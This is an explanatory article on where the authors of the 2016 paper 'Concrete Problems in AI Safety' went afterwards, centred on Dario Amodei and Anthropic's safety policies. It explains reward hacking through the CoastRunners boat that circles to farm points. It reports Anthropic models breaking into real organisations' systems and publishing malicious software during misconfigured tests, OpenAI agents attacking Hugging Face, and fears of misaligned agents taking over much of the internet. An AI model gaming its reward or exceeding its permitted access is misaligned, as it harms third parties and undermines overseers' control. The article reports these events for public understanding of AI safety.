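# Where the authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" went after 2016

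## The 2016 paper and where its six authors then worked

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2016. Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, a research group inside Google, and all three later left the company. Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. In the decade since, the six have worked for companies, nonprofit organisations, a university and a government institute.

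Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. They had in mind a well-meaning designer whose system does damage anyway, and they treated deliberate misuse as a separate subject.

### Objectives and rewards

An engineer who trains a machine-learning system has to supply an objective function, a rule that scores how well the system is doing. For a speech recogniser, the score may be the share of words transcribed correctly, and for a program that plays Go, the probability of winning. Training repeatedly adjusts the system to improve the score. Anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the objective function has no effect on training.

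Reinforcement learning applies this to systems that act. The system, called an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is also a number. It then acts again, in surroundings its earlier action may have changed. Training aims to find a way of acting that collects as much total reward as possible over time. The function that assigns the rewards is called the reward function. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward.

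Amodei and colleagues wanted to study accidents partly because reinforcement learning was showing more promise, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were generally becoming more autonomous. A system that runs an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct, while a speech recogniser that fails produces a bad transcript.

### The five problems

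The authors grouped their problems by where in the design things go wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. *Negative side effects* occur when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the world. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The objective doesn't mention the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office holds too many such things to list. A more general remedy would penalise any change, by subtracting from the reward some distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called this very naive. The robot would also resist changes that other people make and changes that happen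 naturally. A better comparison is with the state the room would have reached had the robot stood still, although standing still isn't safe for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

*Reward hacking*, the other way to get the objective wrong, happens when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The robot can disable its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans. Amodei and colleagues traced such failures to several general causes, including Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. For example, if the robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because cleaning ordinarily uses bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei later described a real instance from a boat-racing video game in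 an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The game gave points for passing targets along the course, and a boat could score more by circling in a small lagoon full of targets than by finishing the race.

In other cases the designer knows the right objective but cannot check often whether the system is meeting it. *Scalable oversight* (the paper's abstract has "scalable supervision") is the problem of supervising a system well when human judgement is too slow or expensive to apply to everything it does. The cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone. It could always act correctly by asking everyone in the building about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that asked so often. The designer therefore relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these only roughly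 match what people want. The authors proposed studying reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. Their simplest experiment would reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts at an easy control task and test whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it does with full information.

Finally, an agent with the right objective may still cause harm while it learns. *Safe exploration* is the problem of keeping its trial and error from doing lasting damage. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers often write safeguards by hand, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too near the ground. This works as long as they can anticipate everything that can go wrong.

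*Robustness to distributional shift* concerns how a system behaves in conditions unlike those of its training. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Worse, such a system often stays confident while it fails. If the relation between inputs *x* and correct outputs *y* is the same in training and in use, an engineer can correct for the shift by giving each training example the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the distribution of the training data and *p*\* is that of the data in use. Cases common in use but rare in training then count for more. However, the variance of the estimate becomes very large, even infinite, unless the two distributions are close, and nobody can test whether the relation between *x* and *y* has stayed the same without correct answers from the new conditions.

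Some of the five problems were newer than others. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, which the authors mostly reviewed. For side effects and reward hacking, they offered ideas that they called preliminary.

### How the paper came about

Amodei came to AI safety from speech recognition. He told Wiblin he had found that a recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be nearly perfect on American accents and terrible on British or Indian ones. When he looked for research on failures like this, he found papers scattered across unrelated applications, many of them older than the recent advances in neural networks. He gave this account in August 2016 on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; Conn (2016) published the conversation as *Transcript*. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky,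 who wrote from outside machine learning and had warned about machines more intelligent than people. He thought their work was provocative but too abstract to act on. The paper was meant to fill the gap between these two bodies of work with problems that researchers could test on existing systems and that would still matter for much stronger ones.

The paper was also meant to build support for AI safety research. Amodei and Olah, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic, discussed it in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among co-founders that Anthropic published. Amodei recalled, half in jest, that he had started writing to put off some other project. Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people already accepted as reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions.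 Olah spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The spread of affiliations on the title page was therefore partly deliberate, which matters when treating the six careers as evidence about the field.

Christiano, a coauthor, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced the paper on 21 June in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They credited Google Brain researchers with leading the work and hoped that it would draw more people into safety research, "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere". Olah, another coauthor, wrote Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), published a day later. He described the problems as minor at present but important for future systems, and complained that most earlier discussion had been speculative. MIT Technology Review interpreted this as Google's attempt to find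 a middle way between people who feared superintelligent software and researchers who thought such talk was harming their field.

Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in risks from advanced AI, had close ties to some of the authors but a limited part in the paper. Its head, Karnofsky (2016), recommended the paper in a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as a sign of what the organisation would like to fund. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, but did not name them. Open Philanthropy elsewhere listed Steinhardt and Amodei as science advisors who had gone with Karnofsky to a 2013 meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Karnofsky claimed neither authorship nor funding. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank him among many others for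 discussions and mention only one grant, to Christiano from the Future of Life Institute.

The reception was warmer than Amodei had expected. He told the institute's podcast that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had praised the paper in the press. But Amodei told Wiblin that a year later some colleagues at OpenAI still regarded this kind of research as ordinary machine learning and did not see its connection with the very capable systems that worried him. Olah said in the Anthropic conversation that the list had not held up well, since these were "not really the right problems", and that the paper mattered more as an exercise in consensus. Steinhardt helped to write a successor agenda in 2021.

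### Do real accidents fit the list?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) doubted that they do. The two wrote this short workshop paper at the AI Now Institute in New York and posted it on arXiv in January 2024, although its cases and citations stop around 2020. For each of three of the five problems, they chose real incidents that seemed to match and asked what had actually gone wrong.

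For safe exploration, they picked two fatal crashes. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, and an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Press reports focused on perception. Tesla's system had not distinguished the white side of the truck from the sky, and Uber's had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, instead emphasized Uber's inadequate safety culture, in which managers could check on their test drivers afterward but rarely did. In the Tesla case, it emphasized the driver's over-reliance on automation and a steering-wheel check that did not keep the driver engaged.

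Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led subscribers to sue over the exposure of their viewing records. They argued that calling such effects unintended assumes a benevolent designer, while a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power. Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but Watson's recommendations did not change. The programme closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

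Much of this falls outside the scope of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which covers only wrong objectives, careless training and other errors in implementing machine learning. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related subjects that deserve their own work. By that division, the Netflix suit is a privacy case, and a harm that a firm knowingly accepts is not an accident. The Watson episode arguably belongs under distributional shift, because medical practice had changed and the system's sources described the older practice. Raji and Dobbe did not examine distributional shift.

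The crashes are harder to dismiss. At its broadest, the 2016 definition covers any system that a designer built for one purpose and that produced harmful and unexpected results, and both cars fit it. But where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses human oversight of exploration, the difficulty it describes is that there may be too many actions for people to check or too little time to judge them. Uber had a working means of oversight and its managers neglected it, which no method for any of the five problems would have fixed. The crashes therefore show that the list is not a full account of why AI systems hurt people, which its authors never claimed it was, but the five still stand as research problems. The crashes also give a safety researcher a reason to care about the choice of employer, since managers decide whether anybody uses the safeguards.

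### The authors and the places open to them

None of the six was a senior figure in machine learning in June 2016. Amodei had a physics doctorate from Princeton, had done a short postdoc, and had worked at the Chinese company Baidu before Google. By his own account, he had been part of the mainstream machine-learning community for about a year and a half. Olah, his co-lead author, who sat next to him for a time, had no undergraduate degree. He had won a Thiel Fellowship, and recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that the $100,000 had won over the doubtful adults in his life. He was already known for his visual explanations of neural networks. Amodei introduced Mané, who now uses the name Dandelion Mané and the pronoun "they", simply as another Google Brain researcher.

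Steinhardt and Christiano were doctoral students. Schulman was one of OpenAI's founders. The institutions were less separate than the printed affiliations suggest, because Christiano did less than half of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor for the research organisation Theiss Research.

A researcher who wanted to work on such problems full time had few places to go. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had studied the safety of advanced AI for years, but the six authors considered that work more philosophical than their own and far from modern machine learning. MIRI was moving closer to it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* described a new project, presented at a conference in 2016, on systems that resemble present-day ones. Google also owned DeepMind, a laboratory in London. Two weeks before the paper appeared, DeepMind had announced joint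 work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*. Google Brain had encouraged the six to publish, and they thanked it for a supportive environment, though Olah's round of 20 conversations suggests that gathering support took some effort.

The clearest figures are for OpenAI in July 2017, when Amodei told Wiblin that the laboratory had about 55 people. Amodei put the number doing technical safety work at three or four. The safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third member due in a few weeks. When the paper came out in June 2016, OpenAI employed one of its authors and had no safety team, because Amodei had not yet started it. He moved there in July 2016 and was the first of the three Google authors to leave.

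## Dario Amodei: from Google to OpenAI to founding Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, after about four and a half years. He founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021 and has run it since. His doctorate was in physics, but he began his career in biology. Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had hoped to find treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to find such treatments.

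Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google. On Conn's podcast in August 2016, he said his time at Google had made him worry more about unpredictable failures, though he did not explain why he had left Baidu. Google's photo application had labelled Black people as gorillas, which Amodei blamed partly on training data made up largely of white faces. He thought a better system would have detected unfamiliar input and lowered its confidence. Over the previous year he had also become interested in reinforcement learning.

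Amodei did not complain about Google on the podcast. He said the 2016 paper was an agenda, and he wanted to follow it with experiments on real systems. He was doing some of that work at OpenAI and planned to keep collaborating with Google. Since he arrived, several people had told him they wanted to work on the same topics. Unlike writers such as Bostrom, he wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher guesses how a system might fail, tests for it, finds that the guess was partly right and tries again.

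According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, Amodei was a team lead for AI safety at OpenAI when he helped present an intern, Joshua Achiam, with a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had called Achiam a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety at a company meeting. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its change from a charity into a business, and when the case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the judge let the jury see a photograph of the trophy. The episode suggests that people at OpenAI argued openly about safety in those years, and that Amodei was willing to side with an intern against a founder.

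### The boat race

In December 2016, Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark published an early result, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. It describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, the boat-racing game that Amodei later mentioned to Wiblin. The game was one of many in Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents.

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would correlate with finishing the race, so they used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill.

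The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score, the measure the researchers had chosen, was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) later diagnosed the problem more exactly. The targets acted as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward meant to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based reward, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the distance the boat has covered along the course. A move from *s* to *s*′ then receives γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount that the agent applies to later rewards. Over a run of *T* steps,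 the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. With γ equal to 1, a boat that circles back to where it began receives a total of zero. CoastRunners rewarded every hit and never subtracted anything, so a boat could collect unlimited reward by circling.

Amodei and Clark proposed three remedies. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to get the boat out of the lagoon. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal is usually to finish. They saw a problem with the third remedy, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might also leave the road in a setting where doing so has serious consequences.

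The episode involved one agent in one game, and the two authors called it harmless and amusing. It is useful evidence because nobody designed the flaw. Competent engineers picked an obvious reward for ordinary reasons and did not see the problem until they watched the boat. That January, Amodei (2017) presented it in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* as reward hacking "in the wild", alongside video clips on safe exploration and distributional shift. He had no clip for side effects or scalable oversight, but he worked on oversight with Christiano, coauthoring the early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and on debate between AI systems.

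### The case for larger models

Amodei believed that safety research has to proceed by experiment. If so, it can only study failures that existing systems are capable of. An AI steering a boat in a video game, for example, can exploit a badly chosen reward, but it has no language, so it cannot mislead its supervisor or misread an instruction. This limit gives a safety researcher a reason to want stronger systems and to work where people are building them.

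In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) looked back at the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development and asked what anyone would have done with the time. He wrote that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was writing in hindsight, as the head of a company that had kept building throughout, but his argument agrees with what he said about experiments in 2016.

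At OpenAI the argument led to language models. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic published, Amodei recalled that they scaled up models partly because earlier ones were too weak for training with human feedback to do much. There was also a technical reason to expect size to help. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues at OpenAI reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. When neither data nor computing power is the bottleneck, the error, *L*, depends on the number of adjustable parameters, *N*, roughly as *L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076), so ten times as many parameters lower the error by about 16%. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion. The formula predicts that this increase would lower the error by about 30%.

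OpenAI (2020) credited Amodei with helping to build both models and with setting its research direction together with co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Amodei had justified this line of work partly by its use for safety research. Within months of GPT-3's release, OpenAI began selling access to its models as its first commercial product.

The argument also applies to every new generation of models, because each can fail in ways the previous one could not, so there is always something to learn from building the next. Some people who followed AI safety were uneasy about this before Amodei left OpenAI. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the day of the announcement, links to an August 2020 post about whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk.

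### Leaving OpenAI

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. Amodei, the vice president of research, had told staff at a meeting earlier that month that he was proud of their work and that "we share the same goal". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to collaborating for years to come. According to OpenAI, Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research.

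Amodei has since given a harsher account of why he left OpenAI. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders and that technical disagreements were not the cause. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and model releases. He was blunter in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. He told her that there had been disagreements about safety, but that every AI company has those and "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he had seen dishonesty and what he called disturbing patterns of behaviour, though he named nobody in that answer.

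Press accounts still tend to emphasize safety. Business Today (2026) presented the Bloomberg interview as an explanation of how concerns about safety and governance had led to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, wrote that Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. Both accounts may be true, but they present a complaint about particular people as a disagreement over research priorities, and Amodei himself has distinguished between the two.

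All the accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. In 2020 both sides had good reason to be courteous, and by 2026 Amodei was running OpenAI's main competitor. The Musk trial produced related sworn evidence from Mira Murati, who took charge of research, product and partnerships at OpenAI when Amodei left and later became its technology chief. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes her recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. This resembles Amodei's complaint, but most of the events she described happened after Amodei left, and she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. The jury's rejection of Musk's claims, reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*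 (Tabios, 2026), doesn't settle the matter either, because those claims concerned OpenAI's turn to profit.

The accounts agree most closely on how much control Amodei had. OpenAI credited him with helping to decide what it studied, but by his own account he did not decide what it released or how it governed itself. A university post or an independent institute would have freed him from leaders he distrusted, but neither could have trained a successor to GPT-3. He needed his own company to keep building such models and make those decisions himself.

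### How Anthropic was supposed to work

Amodei wanted a company whose influence would reach beyond its own products. In the November 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods so that others could adopt them, and that its example would push competitors to behave better. He calls this a "race to the top", by which he means using ordinary market pressures, such as the competition for staff, to spread good practice. He insists that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

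Amodei's favourite example is hiring. Many candidates joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

Large models are expensive, so the organisation had to be a business. Amodei told Chang that he had learned from earlier employers to choose a business model that did not conflict with his values. Consumer companies gain by holding people's attention, which he thought led to addiction. Business customers pay for useful work and care about trust over many years. He admitted that conflicts remain but said there are fewer of them.

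Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter names a public purpose. Directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, which protects them if they turn down profit but does not require them to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to strengthen the company's commitment to its purpose. As Anthropic described it in September 2023, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company would gain the right to elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the Trust could resist ordinary pressure from investors but probably not their united opposition.

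The Responsible Scaling Policy, also from September 2023, was meant to constrain Anthropic itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes it as additional safeguards that Anthropic must introduce when its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. The policy originally grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic would test each model for warning signs. If it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to put the next level's safeguards in place before release.

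One threshold covered models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the third level. That level required extra measures to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. The original policy committed Anthropic to delay release or stop training larger models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

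This pledge to pause mattered most because it meant that, on paper, a test result could force the company to stop. That addressed the worry that a safety researcher inside a company has no power to stop anything.

### The plan under pressure

Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The rewritten policy relied instead on published safety plans and risk reports. A week before the new policy took effect, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had admitted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company struggled to balance safety against commercial pressure.

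One argument for the change is that if one company stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same models a little later from less careful developers. But Anthropic had meant to set an example, and the new condition removes the original pledge when the company is level with its competitors or behind them, which is when the pledge would have been hardest for Anthropic to keep.

On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. These were accidents in the sense used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", since the engineers had intended a contained exercise. They happened at a company founded and still run by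 people who took the paper seriously. In a worse incident the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He told every developer, including his own company, to act as if the incident had been its own.

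Amodei had once asked what anyone would do with the extra time if the next models were delayed. He now argued that researchers could use it to study current models, which he called a "gold mine" of information about how alignment fails, and that an extra year or two of this could greatly reduce the risk. He had earlier justified building larger models with the same belief that studying them would help make AI safer.

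His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, somewhat as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access, so that they could check whether it followed its stated practices and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models.

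In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as the first such team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

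The first results came on 5 November and were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question that worried Amodei, how much AI was speeding up AI research inside his company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and did so, adding that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

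A company has a legitimate reason to withhold facts that would speed up its competitors, particularly if it wants the field to slow down. Still, only six outsiders know considerably more than before, and everyone else has to take their word for it. That is a real improvement on having to take Anthropic's word, but less than most readers of CNA's list of exceptions would have expected.

### The second essay

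Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public. He announced that the company had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company says it will wait longer if the safeguards are not good enough in January.

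Anthropic is also trying out a rule for recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on making later models more capable. Security and safety research is exempt. The delay gives people time to examine the new model before using it to build the next one.

Amodei asked for laws that go further. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to every company at or near the frontier, and the responsible agency could extend it. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before they train it, use it internally or sell it. Government bodies or licensed auditors would test the models, and companies would have to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. An agency could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. States could pass stricter laws,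 and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed Reuters' point that Anthropic's own 14 days fall far short of the 60 to 90 it wants for everyone. A company that waited three months alone would lose ground to competitors that carried on, which is the usual reason for wanting a law. The six-week delay deserves more credit than the 14 days because it applies to the main product. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quoted Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

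But Anthropic made these decisions from a strong position. In June, Amodei had told Chang that its models were very far ahead. Even the weakened February policy allowed the company to pause if it had a significant lead, so the delay is not evidence of what it would do without a lead.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics of Amodei have long argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up AI development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic races toward superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that other companies follow it in both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's safety standards still far too low. He also slightly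 doubts the hiring story, because a candidate who wants to seem a good fit at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring about it, leading the other company to overestimate how much it matters.

Amodei accepts part of the criticism. He wrote in November that the race to the top works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the record justifies the strategy, because Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead. He told Chang that cutting off access to its models in China cost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue, and that keeping its Mythos model from general release because of the cyber risk also hurt it commercially. These are his own estimates, but Anthropic did make both decisions, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have made neither.

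In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, and Mowshowitz seized on this. The disagreement then comes down to how much more Anthropic influences its competitors' safety practices when it is first than when it is second or third, and how much faster everyone moves because it is first. Nobody has measured either, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

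Some of what happened in the autumn of 2026 supports Amodei. OpenAI promised almost at once to match the commitment on evaluators, and several large companies then pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He predicts this kind of copying. Slowing down has spread much less. Punto Informatico noted in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* that Anthropic, like its competitors, kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay. Reuters reported one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Working with evaluators means some trouble and loss of privacy for a developer, but a delay can lose it customers, so it is not surprising that companies copied the less burdensome measure.

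Anthropic also sells products to businesses on an enormous scale, although OpenAI had described it in 2020 as a company that would do less product development. Amodei told Chang that he had long expected it to earn more than any other AI company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

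Amodei says much the same. He told CBS News in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making these decisions, as Fortune (2025) reported. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied that no one had. He and his critics disagree about how much the law should do. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he fears authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first and because he believes people can build AI safely. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, by contrast fears that rules written around the largest companies would shut out everyone else, and that nobody would control the regulator.

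The American government has shown little interest in slowing down. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Unless Congress acts, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training.

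## Chris Olah: taking interpretability from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic

Chris Olah, who led the 2016 paper with Amodei, has since worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Amodei has. He stayed at Google about two years longer than Amodei before joining OpenAI, then left in December 2020, the same month as Amodei, to help found Anthropic. At all three companies he worked mainly on interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain its behaviour.

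"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include interpretability among its five problems, and it mentions the nearest subject, transparency, only in a list of related topics. Olah therefore helped lead an agenda that left out his own speciality, and his later career can't be read as an attempt to carry out that agenda.

### Into Google without a degree

Olah left university to support an acquaintance whom police had accused of making bombs around the time of the G20 summit in Toronto. He told 80,000 Hours that he went to the bail hearings, took notes and sat through the trial, which ended in acquittal on every charge. He then designed software for 3D printers, and about a year into his Thiel Fellowship he switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a seminar in Toronto and for six months or a year treated Olah much like a graduate student.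 Olah was already friends with Amodei, then a graduate student.

Olah got into the field by emailing people, and spent a week on some of the emails. Yoshua Bengio accepted him as a doctoral student, but he didn't go. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, who had helped to found Google Brain, took him on as an intern for two years in a group of about 30 people. His lack of a degree caused more trouble with immigration than with employers, because almost every American work visa requires one, and he needed the visa for people of "extraordinary ability". One university later encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him.

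Olah's early reputation came from drawing. He thought that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining illustration with knowledge of machine learning, though not exceptional at either. He complained that scientists pile up "research debt", by which he meant bad notation, half-digested ideas and poor explanations that every newcomer must struggle through. In 2017 he helped found Distill, an online journal for unusually clear explanations, many with interactive diagrams. It published the main results of his years at Google and OpenAI.

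### The safety argument

Olah is open about his two motives for working on interpretability, curiosity and safety. He wanted to know how neural networks do things that nobody can write a program to do, such as recognising what is in a photograph, and he would have found the question irresistible even if AI posed no risk. He set out the safety argument in an earlier interview that summer, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

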